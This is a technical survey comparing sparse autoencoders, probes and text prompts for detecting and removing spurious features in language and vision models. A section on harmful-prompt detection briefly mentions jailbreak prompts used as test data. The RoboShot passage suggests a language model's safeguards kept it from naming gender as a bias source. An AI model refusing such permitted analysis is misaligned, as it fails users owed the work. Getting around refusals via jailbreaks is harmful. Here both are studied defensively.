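The last two rows use a direct comparison because validation data with wrong labels or from the wrong distribution is not a reliable basis for choosing a method.

The shifted data is most relevant to spurious features, which by definition may fail on other data. Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the SAE probes were relying on spurious latents. They gave a language model descriptions of the eight latents in a probe, asked it to rank them by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. In two of the three tasks they examined, this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

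Even a relevant latent could be too narrow, which was a larger problem. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. An image latent could similarly respond to one hospital's watermark but not another's.

Access to the whole text also affected the comparison. On a sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 2.2% of the time when they used only the last token, and 19.6% of the time when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. The higher figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learns how to weight the tokens. The SAE in the butterfly study had a similar advantage, so any method compared with it should also use every patch.

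### Two faulty datasets, found with and without an SAE

The same study contains two case studies that Peng and colleagues leave out of their summary. Both concern flaws that nobody had been using the SAE to look for.

In one dataset, a single latent separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, which made the punctuation a spurious feature.

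To check whether they had needed the SAE, the researchers ran the ordinary logistic regression probe for AI text on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of unrelated text. The highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks. A reviewer reading that list would have reached the same conclusion without an SAE.

The other dataset was CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or not. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. (When CoLA's creators checked their labels with native speakers, the speakers disagreed with 13%.) Logistic regression also flagged sentences that were wrongly labelled as grammatical.

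The latent did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two had about the same accuracy on all sentences when scored against the corrected labels. The latent therefore did worse on the correctly labelled sentences. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and the latent is 30 points more accurate on that quarter, it must be about 10 points less accurate on the rest. The latent disagrees with the original labels more often than logistic regression does, and only some of those disagreements are correct.

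Subhash and Josh still see a practical case for SAEs here. Ready-made descriptions of the latents made the flaws considerably easier to find, and they tried the probe on unrelated text only after their supervisor, Neel Nanda, suggested it. They also expect the probe to miss a spurious feature that is only the second or third most relevant.

An SAE could reveal spurious cues that a review of the top-scoring patches would miss. Suppose a melanoma classifier adds 3 to the score of any patch with a ruler and 1 to any patch with a skin marker. If nothing else affects the score, every ruler patch outranks every marker patch, and a reviewer who looks at the top 16 sees only rulers. An SAE with a latent for each object would list them separately. The reviewer could also remove the ruler's direction from the activations, retrain the classifier and look again, but would have to retrain for each cue.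 The two text datasets don't show which approach works better, because each had one dominant flaw.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on one safety task, detecting harmful user requests to a chat version of Gemma 2, and reported the results in an informal update in 2025. They expected a probe built from a few SAE latents to ignore incidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

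They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some harmful prompts also contained a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's refusals. To make harmless prompts that looked harmful, they wrapped dangerous text in an innocent instruction, such as a request to count its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent instructions.

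A dense linear probe, which uses every coordinate of the activation, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar test prompts, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

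Part of the cause was information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. A dense probe trained on the reconstruction had an AUC only 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. A chest drain is a much simpler concept, so this explanation should apply less to it.

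The project nevertheless produced a good example of surfacing. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. They note that this also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with probes alone unless they had read through the data, but they accept that the method of Kantamneni and colleagues could have revealed the pattern.

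The group decided to give basic SAE research lower priority and to keep SAEs for tasks such as debugging datasets. The division of labour in *Position* is similar, with the SAE finding the cue and the probe detecting it.

### Choosing CLIP latents with labels for the spurious feature

Both sets of negative results come from language models, and image encoders may behave differently. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found that a typical CLIP image patch activated 300 to 700 latents, compared with 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for the older language model GPT-2. Some of the difference may come from the SAEs' settings. But if a patch needs hundreds of latents, a probe limited to 16 of them could lose even more in CLIP than in a language model.

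Joseph and colleagues used SAEs to remove known spurious features from CLIP. In CelebA the task was to predict gender, and blond hair was the spurious feature. In Waterbirds it was the background. They divided the training images into a set $D_A$ with the spurious feature and a set $D_{\bar A}$ without it, then selected every latent $j$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_A}[f_j(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)]>\tau.$$

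They set these latents to zero in one layer of CLIP and classified the images by comparing them with text prompts. They chose the threshold $\tau$ on validation images, using accuracy for each combination of class and spurious feature. The method therefore needs labels for the spurious feature both to select latents and to tune the threshold. It tests the removal of a known feature but does not test whether latents can reveal unknown ones.

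The strict tuning was meant to raise both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed tuning put the worst group first and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. This table gives the best worst-group accuracy, in percent, across all layers and SAEs. The same rule was used to select neurons and latents.

| Task and tuning | Unmodified CLIP | Random latents removed | Selected neurons removed | Selected latents removed |
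|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 36.6 |

The selected latents did best in every row, and overall accuracy rose slightly in each case, but the strict gains are small. The worst-group figures for CelebA are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 images. If so, the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% is six more correct answers. The SAEs were also tried in more configurations than the neurons, with 58 combinations of layer and SAE on CelebA against 12 layers. Random latents were tried in the same 58 combinations and gained almost nothing, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. Random latents from a trained SAE are a different control from a dictionary of random directions. On Waterbirds,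 even the best result is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

The selection rule may have limited the gains, because it doesn't separate the spurious feature from the class. Suppose that 90% of images with water in the background show waterbirds, compared with 10% of those with land. If a latent has a value of 1 for water and 0 otherwise, its mean activation differs by 1 between the two backgrounds. For a latent that responds in the same way only to waterbirds, the difference is 0.8. Any threshold below 0.8 selects both latents, and setting both to zero removes real evidence of the class along with the background. Comparing images within each class would avoid this without requiring extra labels.

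Joseph and colleagues did not try a difference-of-means direction, a linear probe or a text prompt on these two tasks, although they had the labels needed for the first two methods. Their results show that SAE latents are better than neurons for removing a known feature from CLIP, but not whether an SAE is worth training for that purpose.

Their experiment on typographic attacks does include a rival method. In these attacks, someone writes the wrong class name on an object, and CLIP reads the word instead of recognising the object. The researchers can add the writing themselves, so labelling takes almost no effort. They removed 495 of the SAE's 49,152 latents in the last layer, which lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 66%, 63% and 54% to 72%, 67% and 79%. Defense-Prefix, which learns a token to place before the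 class name in the prompt, reached 73%, 66% and 83%, so the SAE alone was ahead on only one set, by one point. The two methods together reached 73%, 67% and 88%, which is five points better than Defense-Prefix alone on the third set.

### Supervised probes for medical artifacts

Pahde and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that probes work on named features in images. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of medical image networks to distinguish images with a given artifact from images without it. The artifacts included rulers and band-aids in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays. They also added artificial artifacts, such as a timestamp in images of the gut and extra brightness in X-rays.

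They used each probe to rank new images by how likely they were to contain the artifact. The probes generally ranked images better than the best single neuron, even though the researchers had used labelled validation images to choose that neuron. The results depended heavily on the layer. For example, probes could find pacemakers in later layers but failed in earlier ones. The researchers did not compare the probes with SAE latents, which are meant to mix fewer concepts than neurons do and might have come closer to matching the probes.

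Some of the highest-scoring images labeled clean did contain a ruler or a pacemaker that the annotators had missed. Pahde and colleagues turn this into a procedure for working with few labels. A reviewer trains a probe on a handful of examples, corrects the labels of the images the probe ranks highest, and retrains it. Someone must supply the first examples, which the researchers suggest finding by clustering.

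In the researchers' own tests, clustering and related methods found every artifact they considered. These methods needed task labels and a trained classifier, but no SAE or artifact labels. No single method was reliable for every artifact. Rulers formed a cluster when the researchers grouped images by which neurons had contributed to the prediction, but were scattered when they grouped the heatmaps. The added brightness showed up clearly when they grouped images, but not when they grouped neurons. The researchers also knew which artifacts to look for, which is easier than recognising them unprompted.

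Removing an artifact with a probe's direction can reduce accuracy on clean images, which don't contain the artifact. Two methods use the same direction and need the same labels, but one deletes the direction from the activations of every image, while the other does so only when the image seems to contain the artifact. Their accuracy on clean images was as follows.

| Data and planted artifact | Direction deleted from every image | Direction deleted only when detected |
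|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, microscope-like circle | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Images of the gut, timestamp | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, brightness | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The gap in the second row means the timestamp's direction also carried information about disease. Pahde and colleagues suggest that SAEs could help by separating such entangled concepts, but they leave this for future work. The selective method did not fully solve the problem either. Accuracy was only 0.60 when the researchers added the circle to skin photographs of every class.

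### What happens when the labels come from clustering

Most correction methods share this need for labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five of them on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations. Four require group labels, which record both the class of an image and whether it has the spurious feature:

- Group DRO trains the model to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss.
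- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the final layer, on a small set with all groups equally represented.
- P-ClArC deletes the spurious feature's direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC adds a penalty during training for sensitivity to that direction.

The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. It alters training images so that the model's prediction changes, then uses the altered images to break the correlation.

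Delzer and Bender, who ran the study, tested each of the other four methods twice, once with true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters a classifier's heatmaps. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the smallest groups were very small. Auditors most need help in those conditions, since a group of a few images is easy to overlook. Counterfactual knowledge distillation gave the most consistent improvement. The validation sets contained so few images from the smallest groups that even choosing a method's settings was unreliable. The same problem would affect the threshold in Joseph and colleagues' method.

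The study identifies no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for finding the groups, other than labelling by hand. An SAE is an obvious candidate. A reviewer could pick a latent for the spurious feature and use its activations as provisional labels. The study did not try this, but its design would be a useful test of *Position* because it measures whether an imperfect discovery is good enough for a later correction to work.

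### How well the division holds

The AI-text case is the clearest evidence against reserving probes for known concepts and SAEs for unknown ones. The researchers had not specified the punctuation feature in advance for either method, so it was an output in Peng and colleagues' sense, yet an ordinary probe still revealed it. They had trained the probe on the task label, and spurious features correlate with the target by definition, so a probe trained to predict the target can pick them up. Whenever task labels are available, probes are therefore a serious alternative to SAEs for discovering spurious features as well as detecting known ones.

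But a probe can only be trained once someone has named a feature or chosen a task, and an auditor with a new image encoder and no labels can't train one. The contrast in *Position* works best in this situation, but it doesn't by itself favour SAEs, because PCA and k-means need no labels either. The successful headline study compared the SAE with topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, but Peng and colleagues describe no comparison with PCA.

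| What the auditor has | Use of a probe | Use of an SAE | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named feature and labelled examples | Train on the feature | Select the best-matching latents | Dense probes do better on text, while the image studies above compare latents or probes with neurons |
| Task labels only | Train on the task and inspect what scores highest | Rank latents by how well they predict the task | Both found the flaws in two text datasets, and the SAE led in the headline study |
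| No labels | None | Inspect latents in some other order | PCA and clustering are the relevant rivals |

The two results in the middle row are compatible. In the AI-text data, finding one dominant cue was enough. In the headline study, methods scored higher for producing a long list of separate hypotheses, which a single probe direction can't do. So an auditor who suspects several spurious features has more reason to use an SAE than one who wants to know the main feature a classifier relies on.

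Peng and colleagues acknowledge that others may divide the tasks differently. Some researchers think that the most important problems involve known concepts. If so, SAEs deserve less attention even if the argument is right. SAEs may also improve at tasks that involve known concepts. Fel and colleagues' chest-drain study tests one such task by comparing SAE latents with a direction computed from drain annotations.

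In the discussion under *Takeaways*, one reader argues that even an ideal SAE could lose these probing tests. If a model doesn't represent the answer to a question as a single concept, a dense probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues, whereas a probe limited to a few latents cannot. Another commenter agrees that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for unsupervised discovery, but finds them disappointing for practical uses. For an auditor, the point about weak clues applies most to diffuse cues, such as a slight colour shift spread over many latents. A probe could easily detect that shift once someone had labelled it, but a reviewer checking latents one at a time might never notice it.

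## Text prompts as an alternative to image-derived directions

With CLIP, a phrase can replace the labelled images that a supervised probe or a difference of means needs. An auditor who suspects that the background is a spurious feature can type "a photo of a water background" and get a direction in seconds. A language model can also suggest the phrase. However, the direction helps only if image vectors move along it when the background changes.

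### From a phrase to a direction

CLIP scores an image for a phrase $p$ by the cosine similarity between the image vector $x$ and $g(p)$, where $g$ is CLIP's text encoder. In zero-shot classification, which involves no training on the task, CLIP scores the image for one prompt per class and picks the class with the highest score. Waterbirds has two classes, so if the text vectors have length 1, the choice depends only on the sign of $\langle x,c\rangle$, where $c=g(\text{waterbird})-g(\text{landbird})$.

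The background gets its own direction,

$$t=g(\text{“a photo of a water background”})-g(\text{“a photo of a land background”}).$$

A high value of $\langle x,t\rangle$ suggests water. To keep the classifier from using the background, one subtracts the part of the image vector that lies along $t$:

$$x'=x-\frac{\langle x,t\rangle}{\langle t,t\rangle}\,t.$$

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can work and how it can fail. Let the first coordinate be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the second be 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background. Captions of waterbirds often mention water, so let the class direction be $c=(1,0.8)$. A positive score means "waterbird".

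| Image | Unedited score | After removing $(0,1)$ | After removing a direction 30° off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.6 | 1 | −0.06 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Landbird on water | 0.6 | −1 | −0.87 |
| Landbird on land | −2.6 | −1 | 0.06 |

The unedited classifier gets both mismatched groups wrong, and removing the exact background direction corrects them. In the last column, the text direction tilts 30 degrees towards the waterbird direction, as it might if captions that mention water usually describe waterbirds. Removing this tilted direction also removes so much information about the bird that the classifier gets the matched groups wrong, although it gets the mismatched groups right. To avoid this, the tilt in this example must stay below about 27 degrees.

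One can edit the text vectors instead of the image vectors. If $P$ is the matrix that removes $t$, then $\langle Px,c\rangle=\langle x,Pc\rangle$, so the result is the same unless one rescales the edited text vectors. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) edits the text, and its basic version removes every direction spanned by a set of spurious prompts. A calibrated version also uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing once the cue is gone, such as a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water, and shrinks the directions in which the pairs differ most. Both versions require someone to have already named the cue.

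### Asking a language model for the cues

A language model can supply the names of possible spurious features. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) prompts one with the class names and asks for "potential bias" attributes, using no images or labels at this stage. The answer is likely to include words that often occur together in text, such as "camel" and "desert", whether or not one is evidence for the other.

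The simpler of their two methods, PRISM-mini, encodes the proposed attributes with CLIP and removes their directions from both image and text vectors. The full method has the language model write scene descriptions that combine every class with every attribute. It then learns a matrix $P$ that, up to scaling, minimises

$$\sum_{\substack{\text{same class,}\\ \text{different cue}}}\big(1-\langle Pu,Pv\rangle\big)+\sum_{\substack{\text{same cue,}\\ \text{different class}}}\max\big(0,\langle Pu,Pv\rangle-m\big),$$

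where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of two descriptions. The first sum pulls together a waterbird on a lake and a waterbird in a forest. The second pushes apart a waterbird and a landbird on the same lake until their similarity falls below the margin $m$.

The table gives worst-group and overall accuracy in percent for one large CLIP model. The CelebA task here is to recognise hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature.

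| Method | Waterbirds, worst group / overall | CelebA, worst group / overall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 36.4 / 89.3 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Orthogonal projection | 45.3 / 86.4 | 71.1 / 87.0 |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5 / 92.6 | 82.6 / 84.4 |
| PRISM | 84.2 / 93.6 | 84.0 / 86.9 |

On Waterbirds, PRISM even beat FairerCLIP, which uses images and reached 78.1% on the worst group. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) argues that training an extra mapping may only complicate the problem, since an orthogonal decomposition already describes the best available trade-offs. PRISM's lead of almost 15 points over PRISM-mini on Waterbirds is evidence against this, although the two also use different text. The ranking also changed in a second set of results, where calibrated projection beat PRISM on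 Waterbirds (74.0% against 70.2%) and PRISM-mini did worse than unmodified CLIP on CelebA's worst group.

These scores mostly measure how well the method removes a spurious feature, because the feature is easy for a language model to guess on Waterbirds. The class names contain the words "water" and "land", and the prompt for the scene descriptions includes an example that pairs pandas with bamboo and camels with deserts, which are also surroundings. CelebA has fewer such hints, and worst-group accuracy there depended heavily on the language model, ranging from 58.9% with a Llama model to 84.0% with GPT-4o. Two of the five models tested left it below the 72.8% of unmodified CLIP, so a poor list of guesses can reduce accuracy.

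Molahasani and colleagues justify using text by hypothesizing that CLIP's biases in text resemble those in images. To test this, they classified written scene descriptions instead of photographs. The worst group in text scored 33.1%, close to the 38.3% for the worst group in images, but it was a different group, which scored 87.6% in images. The experiment shows that both kinds of input produce large errors, but not that the errors affect the same groups.

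### When the guess is wrong

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, a preprint, compare three ways of using text against a spurious feature:

- Calibrated projection starts from a cue that the user names and edits the text vectors.
- RoboShot asks a language model for helpful and harmful concepts, then strengthens the helpful ones in the image vector and removes the harmful ones.
- TextSpan describes each attention head, a component within CLIP's layers, with a set of text statements. A person reads them, decides which heads encode the background and switches those off.

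The paper's own method, Locate-Then-Correct, finds the heads by comparing mismatched images that CLIP classifies correctly with those it gets wrong. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three sizes of CLIP. The Locate-Then-Correct results are for the version in which CLIP predicts the background labels.

| Method | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
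| TextSpan | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| RoboShot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |

Calibrated projection was the best of the three text methods on two models but performed very poorly on the third. RoboShot's gains came from removing the harmful concepts. Strengthening only the helpful ones gave worst-group accuracy between 42.8% and 45.6%, which was less than a percentage point better than unmodified CLIP on the middle model and no better on the other two.

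The text methods did worse on CounterAnimal, which has photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. All three scored below unmodified CLIP at all three model sizes. The task is to choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so one contrast between two backgrounds is no longer enough.

A test on gender and occupation better separates errors in guessing the spurious cue from errors in removing it. The test measures the gap in accuracy between men and women, averaged over occupations. RoboShot widened the gap on every model, from 16.3 to 18.3 points on the smallest. Without its removal step, RoboShot narrowed the gap to 14.3. Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards in the language model stopped it from naming gender as a source of bias, so RoboShot removed something else. Calibrated projection, which received "male" and "female" from the user, narrowed the gap to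 10.2. The two methods differ in other ways, but the results suggest that RoboShot failed at naming the cue.

A language model may also name a spurious cue but list it as legitimate evidence for a class. Yeo and colleagues ask for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds to strengthen the evidence for each class. Their example answer is "water background" and "land background", which are the cues an auditor would want to remove.

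Results for the same method vary between papers, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. On Waterbirds with a CLIP model of the same size, RoboShot's worst-group accuracy is 45.2% in *PRISM* and 70.5% in Yeo and colleagues' preprint. Unmodified CLIP's is 36.4% and 44.5%, respectively.

### Writing an image as a list of words

SpLiCE avoids the need for a guess by trying a large vocabulary at once. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, take the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a huge collection of image captions, after filtering out near-duplicates. If the columns of $C$ are the text vectors of these entries and $z$ is an image vector, they solve

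$$\min_{w\geq 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

SpLiCE typically describes an image with 5 to 20 words. Its objective has the same form as an SAE's, but its dictionary is fixed and every entry already has a name, so it lies between a text prompt and a learned dictionary. It can find a cue that nobody suspected, but only if the cue has a name of one or two common words.

Bhalla and colleagues look for spurious correlations by averaging the word weights over all images of a class. In CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten strongest concepts for "woman". The only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". A manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. In ImageNet, the word list for monarch butterflies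 included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation images for that class showed purple flowers.

These are examples of surfacing with very little inspection, since a reviewer reads ten or fifty words per class. Bhalla and colleagues describe the search as needing no labels, but grouping the images uses the class labels. The lists also describe the dataset as CLIP encodes it, and don't show that any classifier relies on swimwear to recognise women.

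In a separate experiment on CelebA, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit was selective, but the experimenters had specified which cue to remove.

The vocabulary leaves out part of what CLIP encodes. Image classification was far more accurate with SpLiCE's reconstructions than with those from a dictionary of random vectors, yet SpLiCE's were often no closer to the original CLIP vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing part to non-semantic "noise", and in their theory they assume that CLIP ignores factors such as lighting and camera orientation. The loss is small for their purpose, but it could include a scanner's texture or a slight colour cast that an auditor needs to find.

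### Using text to choose SAE latents

A recent method combines a prompt with an SAE. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a conference paper at ICLR 2026, propose DIAL, which needs no labels for the images but does need the name of the cue. It works as follows:

1. Classify every image with CLIP and treat the predictions as provisional labels. Flag the images whose nearest class average, or nearest neighbours, disagree with their label.
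2. Use a prompt such as "a photo of a male" and its negation to split the images into a set $P_a$ with the cue and a set $N_a$ without it.
3. Score each SAE latent $j$, with value $z_{ij}$ on image $i$ and decoder direction $d_j$, by

$$S_j=\left(\frac{1}{|P_a|}\sum_{i\in P_a}z_{ij}-\frac{1}{|N_a|}\sum_{i\in N_a}z_{ij}\right)\cos(d_j,g(a)).$$

4. Keep the latents that account for a chosen share of the total score, and remove part or all of the subspace they span from the flagged images only.

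A second version, DIAL+, searches for latents instead of using a named cue. It switches off each latent in turn, records which ones change CLIP's prediction, and keeps those that do so most often among the flagged images.

Yalavarthi and colleagues compare both versions with zero-shot CLIP and six other methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of these methods. TIE\* shifts each image vector along a direction derived from text prompts. It uses additional data, but no labels, to set the size of the shift.

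| Data (CLIP model) | Unmodified | Calibrated projection | TIE\* | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (smaller) | 78.9 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| CelebA (larger) | 73.4 | 77.7 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Waterbirds (smaller) | 41.4 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| Waterbirds (larger) | 31.9 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Satellite images | 18.1 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| Skin lesions | 42.2 | 21.4 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
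| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.8 | 44.8 | 50.2 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

DIAL did best on skin lesions and on Waterbirds with the larger model. It beat TIE\* by less than a point on CelebA, and it did worse than even calibrated projection on Waterbirds with the smaller model. The COVID-19 figures for unmodified CLIP and DIAL are both multiples of 1/29, so if the worst group has 29 images, DIAL's improvement is one more correctly classified image.

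Because the user names the cue, DIAL's gains are evidence that it removes cues better, not that it finds them better. Much of the gain comes from choosing which images to edit, a step that doesn't use the SAE. On Waterbirds with the larger model, removing the subspace only from flagged images gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 51.6% when it was removed from every image. Yalavarthi and colleagues tried other SAEs in DIAL, but not a difference-of-means direction, an obvious control that requires nothing extra once the prompt has split the images into two sets.

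DIAL+ comes closer to discovery because it isn't told the cue, and it nearly matched DIAL on most datasets. But the evaluation measures accuracy, which could rise after removing any latent that often pushes CLIP towards a mistake. It doesn't check whether the chosen latents represent the background or the skin marking. On Waterbirds with the smaller model, DIAL+ raised worst-group accuracy by less than a point and didn't improve overall accuracy. Like error clustering, it can also miss cues that cause no apparent errors, because it counts latents only among images that look misclassified.

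### Where words run out

Bhalla and colleagues found that text and image vectors form two separate cones, with similarities near zero between the cones, and had to subtract each side's average before SpLiCE would work. Taking the difference between two prompts helps for the same reason. If every text vector contains a common offset $m$, then $(m+s_1)-(m+s_2)=s_1-s_2$, so the offset cancels. This doesn't guarantee that images move in the same direction as text. Bhalla and colleagues also tested how well vectors add by putting two pictures on one canvas and fitting its vector with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors. The cosine similarity between the fit and the actual vector was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for two captions joined together.

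Words with several meanings are another source of error. A dermatology auditor who encodes "ruler" may get a direction that mixes the measuring tool with monarchs. A longer phrase reduces the problem, but only if the auditor notices it. Text inside an image causes a similar confusion. SpLiCE's description of a photograph with a sign included the words on the sign, so a hospital's watermark might appear under the hospital's name rather than under "watermark".

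Some artifacts have no ready name, such as the texture that one scanner leaves on its images. A language model working from the class names "pneumonia" and "healthy" is unlikely to propose this texture, but a reviewer could still recognise it from a row of images grouped by an SAE latent, a principal component or a cluster.

A plain DINO model has no text encoder, but one could learn a linear map from its vectors into CLIP's space. Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier work that found such maps between separate image and text models. With such a map, a prompt would find only features that both DINO and CLIP represent and that the map preserves.

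SAE pipelines that use CLIP's text encoder to name latents share some of these limits. *Discover-then-Name* gives each latent the closest of 20,000 common English words. In its user study, latents whose direction was further from their assigned word had less consistent images, and some latents with consistent images still had inaccurate names. For features that already have a name, using an SAE may not help. On scenes with labelled attributes, the overlap with the true labels was 18.3% for named latents and 22.0% for plain text prompts.

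Choosing latents by their names can also select the wrong ones. When Yalavarthi and colleagues chose latents only by their similarity to the cue's text, worst-group accuracy on skin lesions was 55.8%, compared with 68.4% when they used the difference in activation. On the COVID-19 X-rays, text-only selection gave 34.5%, below unmodified CLIP. This agrees with Dreyer and colleagues' finding that attribution identifies the latents responsible for CLIP's output more faithfully than a direct comparison with text.

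A latent may be sound even when its name is poor. *Discover-then-Name* describes two latents, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, that were both named "bridges". Adding more specific phrases to the vocabulary gave each its proper name. Removing "bridge" from the vocabulary changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those types. An auditor who read only those names would suspect a bias towards European capitals, but the images would immediately show the bridges.

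## Whether dictionary features are stable and better than random ones

Even if all of a latent's top images show bridges, an auditor can't be sure that the encoder has a feature for bridges, because latents with consistent images also turn up in dictionaries whose directions are partly random. The bridge latent may also disappear if the SAE is trained again from a different random start, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the feature.

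### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests showed SAEs missing rare features, also asked how much an SAE's scores on real activations depend on training. They used language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps the random direction it started with, but the encoder still learns when the latent should be active.
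- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random direction. Only its activation threshold and its decoder direction can change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table shows results for SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. Sparse probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five latents most associated with a concept. Guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French.

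| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, one language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and a second used the description to guess which of 100 other texts activated it. The guesses were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

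Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs, but they base this on whichever restricted version did best on each score. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAEs on probing and the soft-frozen decoder came close on editing, but neither came close on both. Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

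The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $u$ is any direction orthogonal to it, the latent may move to

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u.$$

In a space with 2,304 coordinates, a random $r$ is nearly orthogonal to any given concept, so training can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept by matching $u$ to it. The closest latents in Plascencia's synthetic fits were typically no closer than that. Both decoder restrictions also leave the encoder free to learn, and the texts or images that activate a latent depend on its encoder row. High interpretability scores for these two versions are therefore not very surprising.

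The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for an auditor because what each latent responds to is random. Yet with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability in the BatchTopK SAE, a TopK variant that sets its limit on active latents across a batch of inputs. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned a feature through training.

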